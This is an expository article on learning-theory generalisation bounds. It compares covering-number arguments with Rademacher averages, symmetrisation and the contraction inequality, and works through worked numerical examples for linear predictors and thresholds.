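# Rademacher complexity, localisation and contraction as alternatives to covering numbers in learning guarantees

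## What a uniform guarantee is, and how covering numbers give one

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule that fits a finite set of examples will also work on new ones. Its main results are generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a predictor can do on new data than it did in training. These bounds hold with high probability over the choice of examples. A bound is uniform when a single inequality holds for every predictor in a class at once. The older way to prove a uniform bound is to replace the class with a finite list of representatives and count them. The count is called a covering number. A newer way is to measure how well the class can match random noise, using a quantity called the Rademacher average. This method is usually combined with contraction, which removes the loss function from the calculation, and localisation, which restricts attention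 to good predictors to get a faster rate.

### Why a bound for one hypothesis is not enough

Let P be a distribution over examples z = (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label. A hypothesis h maps inputs to predictions, and a loss ℓ(h(x), y) between 0 and 1 scores each prediction. The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example from P. The empirical risk R̂(h) is its average loss on the n training examples, which are independent draws from P. The hypothesis class H is the set of hypotheses under consideration, and the loss class F is the set of functions f(z) = ℓ(h(x), y) with h in H. Most proofs work with F because the risk of h is the expectation of the corresponding f, and the empirical risk is the sample average of f.

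For one hypothesis that somebody fixed before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality settles the matter. It bounds the chance that an average of n independent values in [0,1] strays from its mean:

P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With n = 10,000, the gap is at most 0.014 with 95% confidence.

Learners do not fix their hypothesis in advance, though. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and no input ever repeats. A learner that memorises the training labels has empirical risk 0 under the 0–1 loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), but its risk is 1/2 whatever it predicts elsewhere. The gap is 0.5, not 0.014. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each lookup table taken singly, since the table's empirical risk is far below its risk only on a small set of samples. But the learner picks its table after seeing the sample, and every sample has some table that fits it perfectly.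 Wu (2025) explains in *Generalization via Uniform Concentration* that once the chosen hypothesis ĥ depends on the training set, its n training losses are no longer independent draws, and the gap can be arbitrarily large for a complex enough ĥ.

The standard remedy is to bound the gap for the worst hypothesis in the class:

|R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)| ≤ sup over h in H of |R(h) − R̂(h)|.

The right-hand side does not involve the learner. Uniform convergence means that this side shrinks to zero as n grows. Kandasamy, in *Statistical Learning Theory*, adds the common requirement that a single sample size, depending only on the accuracy and the confidence, must work for every distribution P.

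Controlling the worst gap also shows that training finds a nearly optimal predictor. Let ĥ minimise the empirical risk and let h* be any competitor in H. Then

R(ĥ) − R(h*) = [R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] + [R̂(ĥ) − R̂(h*)] + [R̂(h*) − R(h*)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because ĥ is the minimiser, and each of the others is at most the worst gap, so the risk of ĥ exceeds the best risk in the class by at most twice that gap. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved a converse, which the survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) presents. Uniform convergence is necessary as well as sufficient for empirical risk minimisation to be consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the best in the class as data accumulate. The theorem covers only empirical risk minimisation over the whole class, so it does not rule out another learner succeeding where the worst gap stays large.

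The supremum in a uniform bound includes hypotheses that no sensible learner would return, which can weaken the bound. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a bound can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

### Finite classes

Suppose H contains M hypotheses. Each has a set of unlucky samples of probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²), and the probability of a union of events is at most the sum of their probabilities. So

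P( some h in H has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2M exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, a gap for every hypothesis of at most

√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n ).

This completes the proof. The bound depends on M only through its logarithm. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, going from one hypothesis to a million raises the bound from 0.014 to 0.030.

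Every class is finite on a computer, so the finite-class bound can be applied there. Wu counts 2^(km) functions for m parameters of k bits each, which gives a gap of order √(km/n). This helps only when the total number of bits is well below the number of examples. For a linear predictor with 1,000 weights of 32 bits, the bound at n = 10,000 is 1.05, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1. The count treats two weight vectors that differ in the last bit as unrelated hypotheses, even though they make almost the same predictions.

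### Infinite classes and a single cover

A cover uses this closeness. We measure the distance between two functions in the loss class F by the sup norm, which is the largest difference between their values at any point z. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε whose union contains F. Its logarithm is called the metric entropy. In base 2, this is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a member of F to accuracy ε.

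Fix ε and take a smallest cover of F at radius ε/4. Its centres may as well have values in [0,1], since clipping them to that range moves them no further from any f. For any f in F there is a centre g with |f(z) − g(z)| ≤ ε/4 everywhere. Swapping f for g therefore changes the sample average by at most ε/4, and the expectation by at most ε/4 too. If the gap of f exceeds ε, the gap of g must exceed ε/2. It is then enough to control the centres, of which there are finitely many. Hoeffding's inequality at level ε/2 gives each a failure probability of at most 2 exp(−2n(ε/2)²) = 2 exp(−nε²/2), and the union bound over the centres gives

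P( sup over f in F of |sample average of f − E f| > ε ) ≤ 2 N(ε/4) exp(−nε²/2).

Kandasamy gives this argument, with the same constants, for linear predictors. Cucker and Smale (2001), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Learning*, proved a version for squared loss over any compact class of continuous functions, and they describe their result as a form of the main uniformity estimate in Vapnik's theory. They used Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's, which the proof above uses, so their exponent includes the variance of the loss and their bound improves when that variance is small.

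### A linear class in 1,000 dimensions

Take linear predictors x ↦ w·x in d = 1,000 dimensions, with weight vectors w and inputs x of Euclidean norm at most 1. The loss lies in [0,1] and is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, so changing the prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most that amount. There are n = 10,000 examples, and the guarantee should hold with 95% confidence.

First, the cover. If two weight vectors w and v are within ε of each other, then |w·x − v·x| ≤ ‖w − v‖ ‖x‖ ≤ ε for every allowed input, and the losses differ by at most ε as well. A cover of the unit ball of weights therefore gives a cover of the loss class of the same size. To bound that size, choose as many points in the ball as possible with all pairwise distances above ε. These points form a cover, because any uncovered point could join the collection. The balls of radius ε/2 around them do not overlap, and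 they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Comparing volumes,

N(ε) ≤ ( (1 + ε/2) / (ε/2) )^d = (1 + 2/ε)^d.

Because d is an exponent, the covering number grows exponentially with dimension. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the example of a grid with spacing 0.01, which needs 100 points on the unit interval and 10^10 in the five-dimensional unit cube.

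Setting the failure probability to 0.05 leaves the equation

nε²/2 = 1,000 ln(1 + 8/ε) + ln 40.

The two sides are equal at ε ≈ 0.71, where each is about 2,510 and the cover has up to about 10^1089 members. For a predictor with zero training loss, the bound therefore guarantees only that the risk is at most about 0.71, when the maximum possible risk is 1. Lowering this bound to 0.1 with the same argument would take about 880,000 examples.

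Some of this is slack in the proof. Splitting ε evenly between approximation and deviation is convenient but not optimal, and a finer cover, of radius about 0.027, lowers the bound to 0.52. Tightening the volume argument would gain less. Wu also shows that the ball needs at least (1/ε)^d smaller balls, and even if that lower count were attainable, the best choice of radius would still give about 0.48. Better constants are therefore not enough, and the remaining weakness is in the method. According to Wu, the sup norm is too strict a distance, an average-like one would be better, and a single resolution is too crude. The dependence on dimension can be avoided for this class, because covers that measure distance on the sample need not grow with d.

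The step from weights to losses multiplies every distance by the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the weights. This constant was 1 in the example, but Kandasamy warns that in multi-layer networks it may be so large that treating it as a constant makes little sense.

### When the sup norm gives nothing at all

For some very simple classes, the sup-norm bound is vacuous at every sample size. One example is the class of thresholds on a line, where f_t(x) equals 1 for x ≤ t and 0 otherwise. If s < t, then f_s and f_t differ by 1 at every point between s and t, so the sup-norm distance between any two distinct members is 1. A ball of radius below 1/2 therefore contains at most one of them, and since there are infinitely many thresholds, N(ε) is infinite for every ε < 1/2. The 0–1 loss of a threshold classifier has the same problem.

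Yet thresholds are about as easy to learn as an infinite class can be. Uniform convergence over thresholds means that the empirical distribution function approaches the true one at all points simultaneously, which is the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem of 1933.

So the problem is the distance, and the proof above shows where it enters. Comparing the expectations of f and g only requires them to be close on average under P. Comparing their averages on a sample not yet drawn is harder, because the sample points could be anywhere. Cucker and Smale remark that "nothing less would do" than the sup norm at this step of their own proof.

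The way round it is older than their paper. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, removed the expectation from the problem by imagining a second sample of the same size. If some event's frequency in the first sample is more than ε away from its probability, then with probability at least 1/2 the second sample's frequency for that event is within ε/2 of the probability (for n ≥ 2/ε²), and the two samples disagree by more than ε/2. It is therefore enough to bound the disagreement between two samples, and that depends only on how the class behaves on 2n points. Let m(r) be the growth function, the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on r points. Permuting the 2n points between the two halves and applying a union bound over labellings, they obtained

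P( worst gap > ε ) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

Thresholds can label r points in only r + 1 ways, because the labels depend only on how many points lie to the left of t. At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.11, even though the class has an infinite sup-norm covering number.

For binary-valued classes, the VC dimension determines whether uniform convergence holds. It is the largest number d of points on which the class produces all 2^d labellings, so it is 1 for thresholds and infinite for the class of all open subsets of an interval. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that the growth function either equals 2^r for every r or is at most polynomial in r. In the second case, the exponentially decaying factor in the bound outweighs the polynomial growth, and uniform convergence follows. Finite VC dimension is also necessary for uniform convergence under the worst distribution. The classical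 argument needs a sample of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². Later work by Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand, recounted in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026), removed the factor log(1/ε), and the resulting order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is optimal in the worst case.

Counting labellings makes no sense for real-valued functions, which can take a different value at every point. What carries over is the idea of measuring distance only on the sample x₁, …, xₙ:

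( (1/n) Σ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|^p )^(1/p), usually with p = 1 or 2.

This distance never exceeds the sup norm, so a cover never needs more functions than it would in the sup norm. On 10,000 distinct points the thresholds give 10,001 labellings, and the p = 1 distance between two labellings is the fraction of points that lie between their thresholds. Fifty well-spaced thresholds therefore cover all the labellings at radius 0.01, whereas a cover that had to be that close at every sample point would need all 10,001.

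### In what sense the Rademacher average is an alternative

The single-scale proof cannot directly use a cover that depends on the sample, because the cover's centres change with the data and Hoeffding's inequality requires fixed functions. Modern proofs therefore introduce the second sample and then attach an independent random sign σᵢ = ±1 to each example. This gives the Rademacher average of the loss class, which is the expected maximum over F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ). Once the sample is held fixed, only the signs are random, so the proof can use a cover of the values on the sample.

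Covering numbers and Rademacher averages are therefore connected. Rebeschini, in *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining*, bounds the average by ε plus a term of order √(log N(ε)/n), where N now counts balls in the p = 1 distance on the sample. He then improves this bound by chaining, which combines covers at successively finer scales. Alon and colleagues (2026) also use covers and chaining to bound the Rademacher average, and derive their guarantee from that bound. Their theorem extends the optimal binary rate to functions with values in [−1, 1], replacing the VC dimension with a version, d, that ignores variation below a scale γ. A sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² gives error γ + ε. *AI4SLT* (2026), a library of machine-checked proofs in Lean, includes the standard chaining bound, Dudley's entropy integral, and describes it as the canonical bridge from covering numbers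 to complexity measures.

After introducing the random signs, one can either bound the Rademacher average with a cover or try to evaluate the maximum over the class directly. Direct evaluation requires the class to have enough structure to make the maximum tractable, as the class of norm-bounded linear predictors does. Covers require less structure and remain a common introduction to the subject. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), for example, builds its chapter on the generalisation of neural networks around them.

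## Replacing the worst-case gap with a Rademacher average

The Rademacher average of a class F of real-valued functions has an empirical and an expected version. The empirical one holds the sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) fixed, so that only the coin-toss signs σ₁, …, σₙ are random:

Rad_S(F) = E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ].

The expected Rademacher average, Rad(F), is the mean of Rad_S(F) over samples of size n.

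A class with a single function has a Rademacher average of zero, because the positive and negative signs cancel in expectation. A larger class usually has a positive average, because we choose f after drawing the signs, and some f may happen to be large where the signs are positive and small where they are negative. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) treats the signs as a fictitious split of the sample, with the examples with positive signs as a training set and the rest as a test set. If the two sets are the same size, the signed average is half the difference between f's means on them.

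If we sort the n sample points, each threshold function on the line equals 1 on the first k points, for some k, and 0 on the rest. The supremum is therefore the highest point that a fair random walk reaches in n steps, divided by n. Its mean is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.008 at n = 10,000.

Definitions of the Rademacher average differ. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, put an absolute value around the sum and multiply it by 2/n instead of 1/n. The factor 2 only moves a constant from one formula to another, but the absolute value can change the average more substantially. The class whose only member is the constant function 1 has average 0 without it and about 0.8/√n with it. Taking the absolute value is equivalent to adding −f to the class for every f, so the two versions agree for classes that already contain their negatives. If the class contains the zero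 function, the absolute version is at most twice the other. Combining a bound from one paper with an average from another can therefore give a wrong result if their conventions differ.

### Symmetrisation

The claim is that the expected largest gap is at most twice the Rademacher average:

E sup over f of [ E f − (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) ] ≤ 2 Rad(F).

The proof starts, like that of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, with an imaginary second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution, independent of the first. The unknown expectation E f equals the expected average of f on this second sample. The left-hand side is therefore

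E sup over f of E′ [ (1/n) Σ ( f(z′ᵢ) − f(zᵢ) ) ],

where E′ averages over the second sample only. Moving E′ outside the supremum can only increase the value, since a choice of f made after seeing the second sample does at least as well as one made before. This leaves

E sup over f of (1/n) Σ ( f(z′ᵢ) − f(zᵢ) ).

Now exchange zᵢ and z′ᵢ for some i. Both are independent draws from the same distribution, so the exchange leaves the expectation alone, and its only effect on the formula is to reverse the sign of the i-th term. The same is true for any set of exchanges, and so for a random set that coin tosses pick out. The expression therefore equals

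E sup over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ( f(z′ᵢ) − f(zᵢ) ).

Finally, the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. The signs −σᵢ have the same distribution as σᵢ, so each of the two suprema has expectation Rad(F), and the expected gap is at most 2 Rad(F). The same argument bounds the gap in the other direction, where the sample average exceeds the expectation.

This argument works for functions that take any real values and, unlike that of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, does not count labellings. Its first and last steps loosen the bound, while the exchange between them is exact. *Improved Rademacher symmetrization through a Wasserstein based measure of asymmetry* (2016) sharpens the constant by measuring how far the data distribution is from symmetric. In a textbook bound on the variance of the largest deviation, this lowers the coefficient of the main term from 8 to 2 but adds a term of order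 √n for the unnormalised sum. Most learning bounds still use the unsharpened factor of 2.

### From an expectation to a high-probability bound

Symmetrisation controls the gap on average over samples. To get a statement about the sample in hand, Bartlett and Mendelson use McDiarmid's inequality. Suppose a quantity depends on n independent inputs, and changing any one of them moves it by at most c. Then it exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nc²)). With losses in [0,1], replacing one example moves every empirical risk by at most 1/n, so the largest gap also moves by at most 1/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H therefore satisfies

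R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2 Rad(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The term Rad(F) still depends on the unknown distribution. But Rad_S(F) also moves by at most 1/n when one example changes, so it too stays close to its mean. Applying McDiarmid's inequality twice, with half of δ each time, gives a bound in terms of the sample:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2 Rad_S(F) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.012 in the first bound and 0.041 in the second. In exchange for the extra 0.029, the second bound can be used without knowing the distribution. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson point out that complexity measures that hold for all distributions, such as the VC dimension, tend to be conservative, while covering numbers in a distance that depends on the distribution cannot be used when the distribution is unknown.

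For thresholds, the Rademacher average is about 0.008 under every continuous distribution, so the first bound can be computed without knowing which one generated the data. Applying it in both directions, with δ/2 for each, limits the gap to about 0.030, compared with 0.11 from the bound that counts labellings.

For classifiers with values ±1 and the 0–1 loss, the loss is (1 − y h(x))/2. The constant 1/2 adds nothing to the average, and σᵢyᵢ is again a fair random sign, so the average of the loss class is exactly half that of H. The second bound becomes

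R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Rad_S(H) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For other losses, a contraction inequality does the same job, usually with an inequality where this case has an equality.

### The converse

How much does a proof give away by replacing the largest gap with a Rademacher average? At most a constant factor and a term of order 1/√n. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, state the result for functions with values in [0,1], using the version with the absolute value:

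½ Rad(F) − √( ln 2 / 2n ) ≤ E sup over f of | E f − (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) | ≤ 2 Rad(F).

The left-hand inequality follows by reversing the symmetrisation argument. We first centre each f by subtracting its mean. We then introduce a second sample, remove the signs by exchanging examples between the samples, and split each difference f(zᵢ) − f(z′ᵢ) into two deviations from E f. This shows that the signed average of the centred functions is, in expectation, at most twice the largest gap. Restoring the means adds at most |E f| times the absolute average of the signs, whose expectation is at most 1/√n. Dividing by two gives the inequality, with a slightly better constant than the one above.

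The centring term is necessary because a constant function has no gap, yet its Rademacher average with the absolute value is about 0.8/√n. At n = 10,000 the term is only 0.006, so an average well above that means that some function in the class has a large gap. As n grows, the average tends to zero if and only if the largest gap does.

Covering numbers have no such two-sided guarantee in general. Thresholds have an infinite covering number in the sup norm, which gives no useful bound, and covers on the sample can still lose logarithmic factors. For classes whose scale-sensitive version of the VC dimension grows like 1/ε², Bartlett and Mendelson give an estimate of order (ln n)²/√n, derived from covers. Norm-bounded linear predictors in high dimension are such a class, and a direct calculation for them gives 1/√n.

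Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin note that the Rademacher average of a loss class is at least of order 1/√n if some function in the class has positive variance. A bound that contains the average of the whole class therefore cannot give a rate faster than 1/√n.

### Linear predictors without the dimension

Take the predictors x ↦ w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, on inputs with ‖x‖ ≤ R, where R is now a fixed radius. The signed average is linear in w, so

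(1/n) Σ σᵢ (w·xᵢ) = w · ( (1/n) Σ σᵢ xᵢ ).

The best w of length B points in the direction of the vector Σ σᵢ xᵢ. The supremum is therefore (B/n) ‖Σ σᵢ xᵢ‖. The mean of a length is at most the square root of the mean squared length, and in the mean squared length all cross terms σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) with i ≠ j vanish, because the two signs are independent and have mean zero. Hence

Rad_S(H) ≤ (B/n) √( Σ ‖xᵢ‖² ) ≤ BR/√n.

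With B = R = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension, because the signs produce one random vector at a time and only its length matters. By Khintchine's inequality, the mean length is at least 1/√2 times the root mean square length, so for inputs of norm 1 the bound is nearly exact, and the true average lies between 0.007 and 0.01.

For a loss in [0,1] that is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, we will show by contraction that the loss class has a Rademacher average of at most 0.01. The first bound then gives a gap of at most 0.02 + 0.012 = 0.032, compared with 0.71 from the single-scale cover. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 1,040 examples instead of 880,000.

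The middle expression depends on the lengths of the inputs in the sample, so it is smaller than BR/√n when most inputs are short. Bartlett and Mendelson prove the bound for kernel methods, which are linear predictors in a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions. For these methods, ‖xᵢ‖² becomes k(xᵢ, xᵢ), the kernel function with xᵢ as both arguments, and the user doesn't have to write down the features.

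### Measuring the average with random labels

For ±1 classifiers the average has a concrete meaning. The product σᵢh(xᵢ) is 1 when h predicts the sign correctly and −1 when it does not. The signed average is therefore 1 minus twice the error of h on the signs. Taking the best h for each set of signs, and then the mean over signs,

Rad_S(H) = 1 − 2 E_σ [ smallest training error on the labels σ₁, …, σₙ ].

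We can estimate the Rademacher average by replacing the true labels with coin tosses, training on them, and recording the training error. If the best classifier in the class gets 45% of the tosses wrong, the average is about 0.1, and the classification bound adds 0.141 to the training error on the true labels.

*Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) explains intuitively why random labels should matter. They are the worst case for generalisation, since every classifier has risk 1/2 on them. The gap on random labels is therefore 1/2 minus the training error, which is half the Rademacher average, and the gap on real labels should be no larger. This argument is heuristic, and the bound proved by symmetrisation is twice as large.

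Calculating the empirical Rademacher average exactly would take 2ⁿ rounds of empirical risk minimisation, one for each pattern of signs, but a single round gives a close estimate. For functions with values in [−1, 1], Bartlett and Mendelson prove that the supremum for one sample and one draw of signs concentrates around its mean, the expected Rademacher average. At n = 10,000, it is within 0.027 of that mean with 95% confidence.

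Estimating the average from one round of coin-toss labels requires minimising training error on them, which is NP-hard in general for linear classifiers, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin recall. The problem reduces to a linear program when some classifier fits every label, but coin-toss labels rarely allow a perfect fit when examples far outnumber parameters. Where they do allow one, the average is close to 1 and the bound is useless. If an approximate optimiser stops at a training error above the minimum, the estimate of the average is too low and the resulting bound may be false. Most proofs therefore bound the average analytically, as with the linear class.

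*Model Selection and Error Estimation* (Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, 2002) proposed a similar measure that uses the true labels. This is the maximum discrepancy, the largest difference between a classifier's error on one half of the sample and its error on the other. It is computed by flipping the labels in one half and minimising the empirical risk once. It gives a valid bound, with a deviation term of 0.037 at n = 10,000, but the minimisation is just as hard.

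### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran the random-label experiment on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, a version of the Inception network trained on random labels reached 100% training accuracy and about 10% test accuracy, which is chance level. Trained on the true labels without explicit regularisation, it again reached 100% training accuracy, but 86% test accuracy. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception model fitted 95% of the random labels.

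Zhang and colleagues conclude that the average must be close to 1 in the related binary problems. The classification bound then guarantees only that the risk is at most about 1, which is true of any classifier. The bound is the same for the network that learned and the network that memorised, since both come from the same class.

The converse shows that the Rademacher average does not cause this. If a class of binary classifiers fits random labels on almost every sample, its loss class has a Rademacher average of about 1/2, so at n = 10,000 the expected largest gap is at least 0.24, even with the true labels. Some setting of the weights therefore has a large gap, and no uniform bound over the whole architecture can be small, whether it uses Rademacher averages or covering numbers.

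Restricting the class can lower the average. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, AlexNet (an older convolutional network) no longer converged on random labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, though Inception still fitted them. In theory, limits on the norms of the weights can keep the average small however wide the network is. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review bounds of this kind that remain meaningful when parameters outnumber examples. A trained network may not satisfy norm limits tight enough for these bounds to be useful.

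Random labels are also used as a diagnostic. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet's true labels and attached an extra output layer that learned to predict random labels from the network's internal features. By the end of training, this layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The researchers interpret this accuracy as an empirical proxy for the Rademacher average, but it cannot replace the average in a bound, because the features came from training on the true labels, whereas the average requires a search over the class for the best fit to the random ones. A penalty that reduced random-label accuracy to chance raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, but test accuracy fell on CIFAR-100, where a different network was used.

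### Origins and machine-checked proofs

Probabilists used random signs in symmetrisation arguments long before anyone computed with them. Around 2000, Vladimir Koltchinskii proposed using the supremum of the signed average on the actual data as a complexity penalty for model selection. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000), in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, cite a comparison on one such problem in which this penalty did better than cross-validation and penalties based on the VC dimension. They also saw that its main weakness is that the average over the whole class misses the fast rate when some function fits the target perfectly, and they introduced localised averages to fix this. Bartlett and Mendelson then supplied general risk bounds and rules for building the average of a complicated class from those of simpler ones. They also showed that these bounds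 are never much worse than the VC bounds.

The basic bound now has a machine-checked proof. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) used the proof assistant Lean to verify symmetrisation, McDiarmid's inequality and the resulting high-probability bound, along with the BR/√n bound for linear predictors. Their project took more than two years, mostly of manual work. Earlier formal proofs of generalisation bounds had covered finite classes and a few special cases such as thresholds. *AI4SLT* (2026) runs to about 30,000 lines and extends to localised complexities. People planned its proofs and an AI agent wrote them, in about 500 hours of supervised work.

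Formalisation exposed a measurability condition that textbooks usually leave unstated. The supremum over an uncountable class may not be a measurable function of the sample, and then the probability of a large gap may be undefined. Sonoda and colleagues avoid this by requiring the functions to vary continuously with their parameters, so that a countable dense set of parameters gives the same supremum. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, shows that a weaker condition is enough for binary classes when the true labelling belongs to the class. The event that some hypothesis does much worse on the second sample than on the first only has to be measurable up to a set of probability zero. On the usual input spaces, this holds for every class whose predictions depend measurably on the input and a vector of real parameters, including any classifier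 that someone would write as a formula with adjustable weights. Gupta checked the main results in Lean and constructed a class that meets the weaker condition but not the stricter one used in earlier work.

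## Removing the loss function by contraction

The bounds so far contain the Rademacher average of the loss class F, but for linear predictors we calculated the average of the hypothesis class H. That calculation worked because the signed sum is linear in the weights, and applying a loss to each prediction destroys this linearity. The contraction inequality avoids the problem by replacing the loss with a straight line whose slope is the loss's Lipschitz constant.

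Call a function L-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most L. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be L-Lipschitz functions of one real variable, one for each example. Then, for any fixed sample,

E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ φᵢ(h(xᵢ)) ] ≤ L · Rad_S(H).

The contraction inequality allows a different function φᵢ for each example, so φᵢ can depend on the label yᵢ. If φᵢ(t) = ℓ(t, yᵢ), the left-hand side of the inequality is the Rademacher average of the loss class F, so Rad_S(F) ≤ L · Rad_S(H).

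*Rademacher process* (Hsu, 2020) states the inequality for functions that are Lipschitz on some set containing all the predictions; their behaviour elsewhere is irrelevant. For classifiers with values ±1, the 0–1 loss (1 − yt)/2 has slope 1/2 in absolute value, so contraction bounds the Rademacher average of the loss class by half that of H, which we saw earlier is the exact value.

### The proof, one sign at a time

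Fix every sign except σ₁, and let S(h) stand for the other terms, Σ σᵢ φᵢ(h(xᵢ)) over i ≥ 2. Averaging over the two values of σ₁ gives

½ sup over h of [ φ₁(h(x₁)) + S(h) ] + ½ sup over h′ of [ −φ₁(h′(x₁)) + S(h′) ].

The two suprema are separate, so we can merge them into one supremum over pairs:

½ sup over h, h′ of [ φ₁(h(x₁)) − φ₁(h′(x₁)) + S(h) + S(h′) ].

By the Lipschitz property, the difference of the first two terms is at most L |h(x₁) − h′(x₁)|. Now S(h) + S(h′) stays the same if h and h′ trade places, so we may always name the pair so that h(x₁) is the larger value. The absolute value then does nothing, and the expression is at most

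½ sup over h, h′ of [ L h(x₁) − L h′(x₁) + S(h) + S(h′) ].

This is the expression we would have started with if φ₁ were the function t ↦ Lt, so replacing φ₁ with that function cannot lower the expectation. Repeating the step for σ₂, σ₃ and so on replaces every φᵢ with t ↦ Lt, and dividing by n completes the proof.

Each step uses only the Lipschitz constant of one function. If φᵢ has its own constant Lᵢ, the same argument therefore gives the sharper bound

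E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ Lᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

For linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B, this is at most (B/n) √( Σ Lᵢ² ‖xᵢ‖² ), so the bound depends on the root mean square of the constants rather than the largest. Suppose B = 1, the inputs have norm 1 and n = 10,000, and that 1% of the examples have a constant of 10 while the rest have a constant of 1. The bound is then 0.014, whereas using the largest constant for every example would give 0.1. Using separate constants helps when a few labels are outliers or some examples have large weights, although the confidence term still depends on the largest possible loss.

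### The older version with absolute values

The inequality above differs from the theorem in Ledoux and Talagrand's 1991 book *Probability in Banach Spaces*, although authors often credit it to them or to Talagrand alone. The original theorem puts an absolute value around the signed sum, requires φᵢ(0) = 0 for every i, and has a factor of 2L instead of L. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) describes the lemma it uses as a later modification of that theorem, and *High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers* (2026) gives both versions side by side.

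The short proof fails here because, with absolute values, φ₁(h(x₁)) and φ₁(h′(x₁)) can enter with the same sign, leaving no difference for the Lipschitz property to bound. Hsu omits the proof of the absolute version because it takes so much case analysis, and says he would welcome a simpler one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Comparison inequality for Rademacher processes* starts from the more general result that contraction still holds, with factor 1, after applying a convex non-decreasing function G to the supremum, provided every φᵢ is zero at zero. It then gets the factor of 2 by writing |s| as the positive part of s plus the positive part of −s, each of which obeys the inequality with factor 1.

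If a loss is not zero at zero, Hsu subtracts φᵢ(0) from each function and adds the expected absolute value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ φᵢ(0) to the bound. This term is at most 1/√n for losses in [0,1]. In the running example of 1,000-dimensional linear predictors, the version with absolute values therefore bounds the average of the loss class by 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. After symmetrisation and a confidence term of 0.012, the gap in either direction is at most 0.072. Applying the version without absolute values once in each direction, with half the failure probability each time, gives 0.034 for the same guarantee.

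Some recent work still includes an avoidable factor of 2. *MultiRisk* (2025) multiplies each example's term by a known number and bounds the result with the absolute-value version of the contraction inequality. For fixed multipliers between −1 and 1, the factor can be 1 even with absolute values. The Rademacher average is a convex function of the multipliers, so it reaches its maximum when each multiplier is ±1, and multiplying the random signs by fixed values of ±1 does not change their distribution.

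### Lipschitz constants of common losses

For a differentiable loss, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute slope over the range of predictions. In the table, predictions t lie in [−B, B], and labels y are ±1 for the classification losses and lie in [−Y, Y] for squared loss.

| Loss | Formula | Lipschitz constant | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − yt) | 1 | 1 + B |
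| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−yt)) | 1 | ln(1 + exp(B)) |
| Ramp with margin γ | 1 − yt/γ, cut off to lie in [0,1] | 1/γ | 1 |
| Squared | (t − y)² | 2(B + Y) | (B + Y)² |

The last column matters because the confidence term from McDiarmid's inequality scales with the range of the loss. With B = 1 and n = 10,000, hinge loss has the same contraction term as any other 1-Lipschitz loss, but its values go up to 2. This makes the confidence term twice that of a loss with range 1 and raises the bound on the gap from 0.032 to 0.044.

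For squared loss, the slope is 2(t − yᵢ), which is at most 2(B + Y) in absolute value. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) uses (t − yᵢ)² − yᵢ², which is zero at t = 0. The version of contraction without absolute values does not need this subtraction, but it does no harm, because yᵢ² doesn't involve the hypothesis and so its signed average is zero in expectation.

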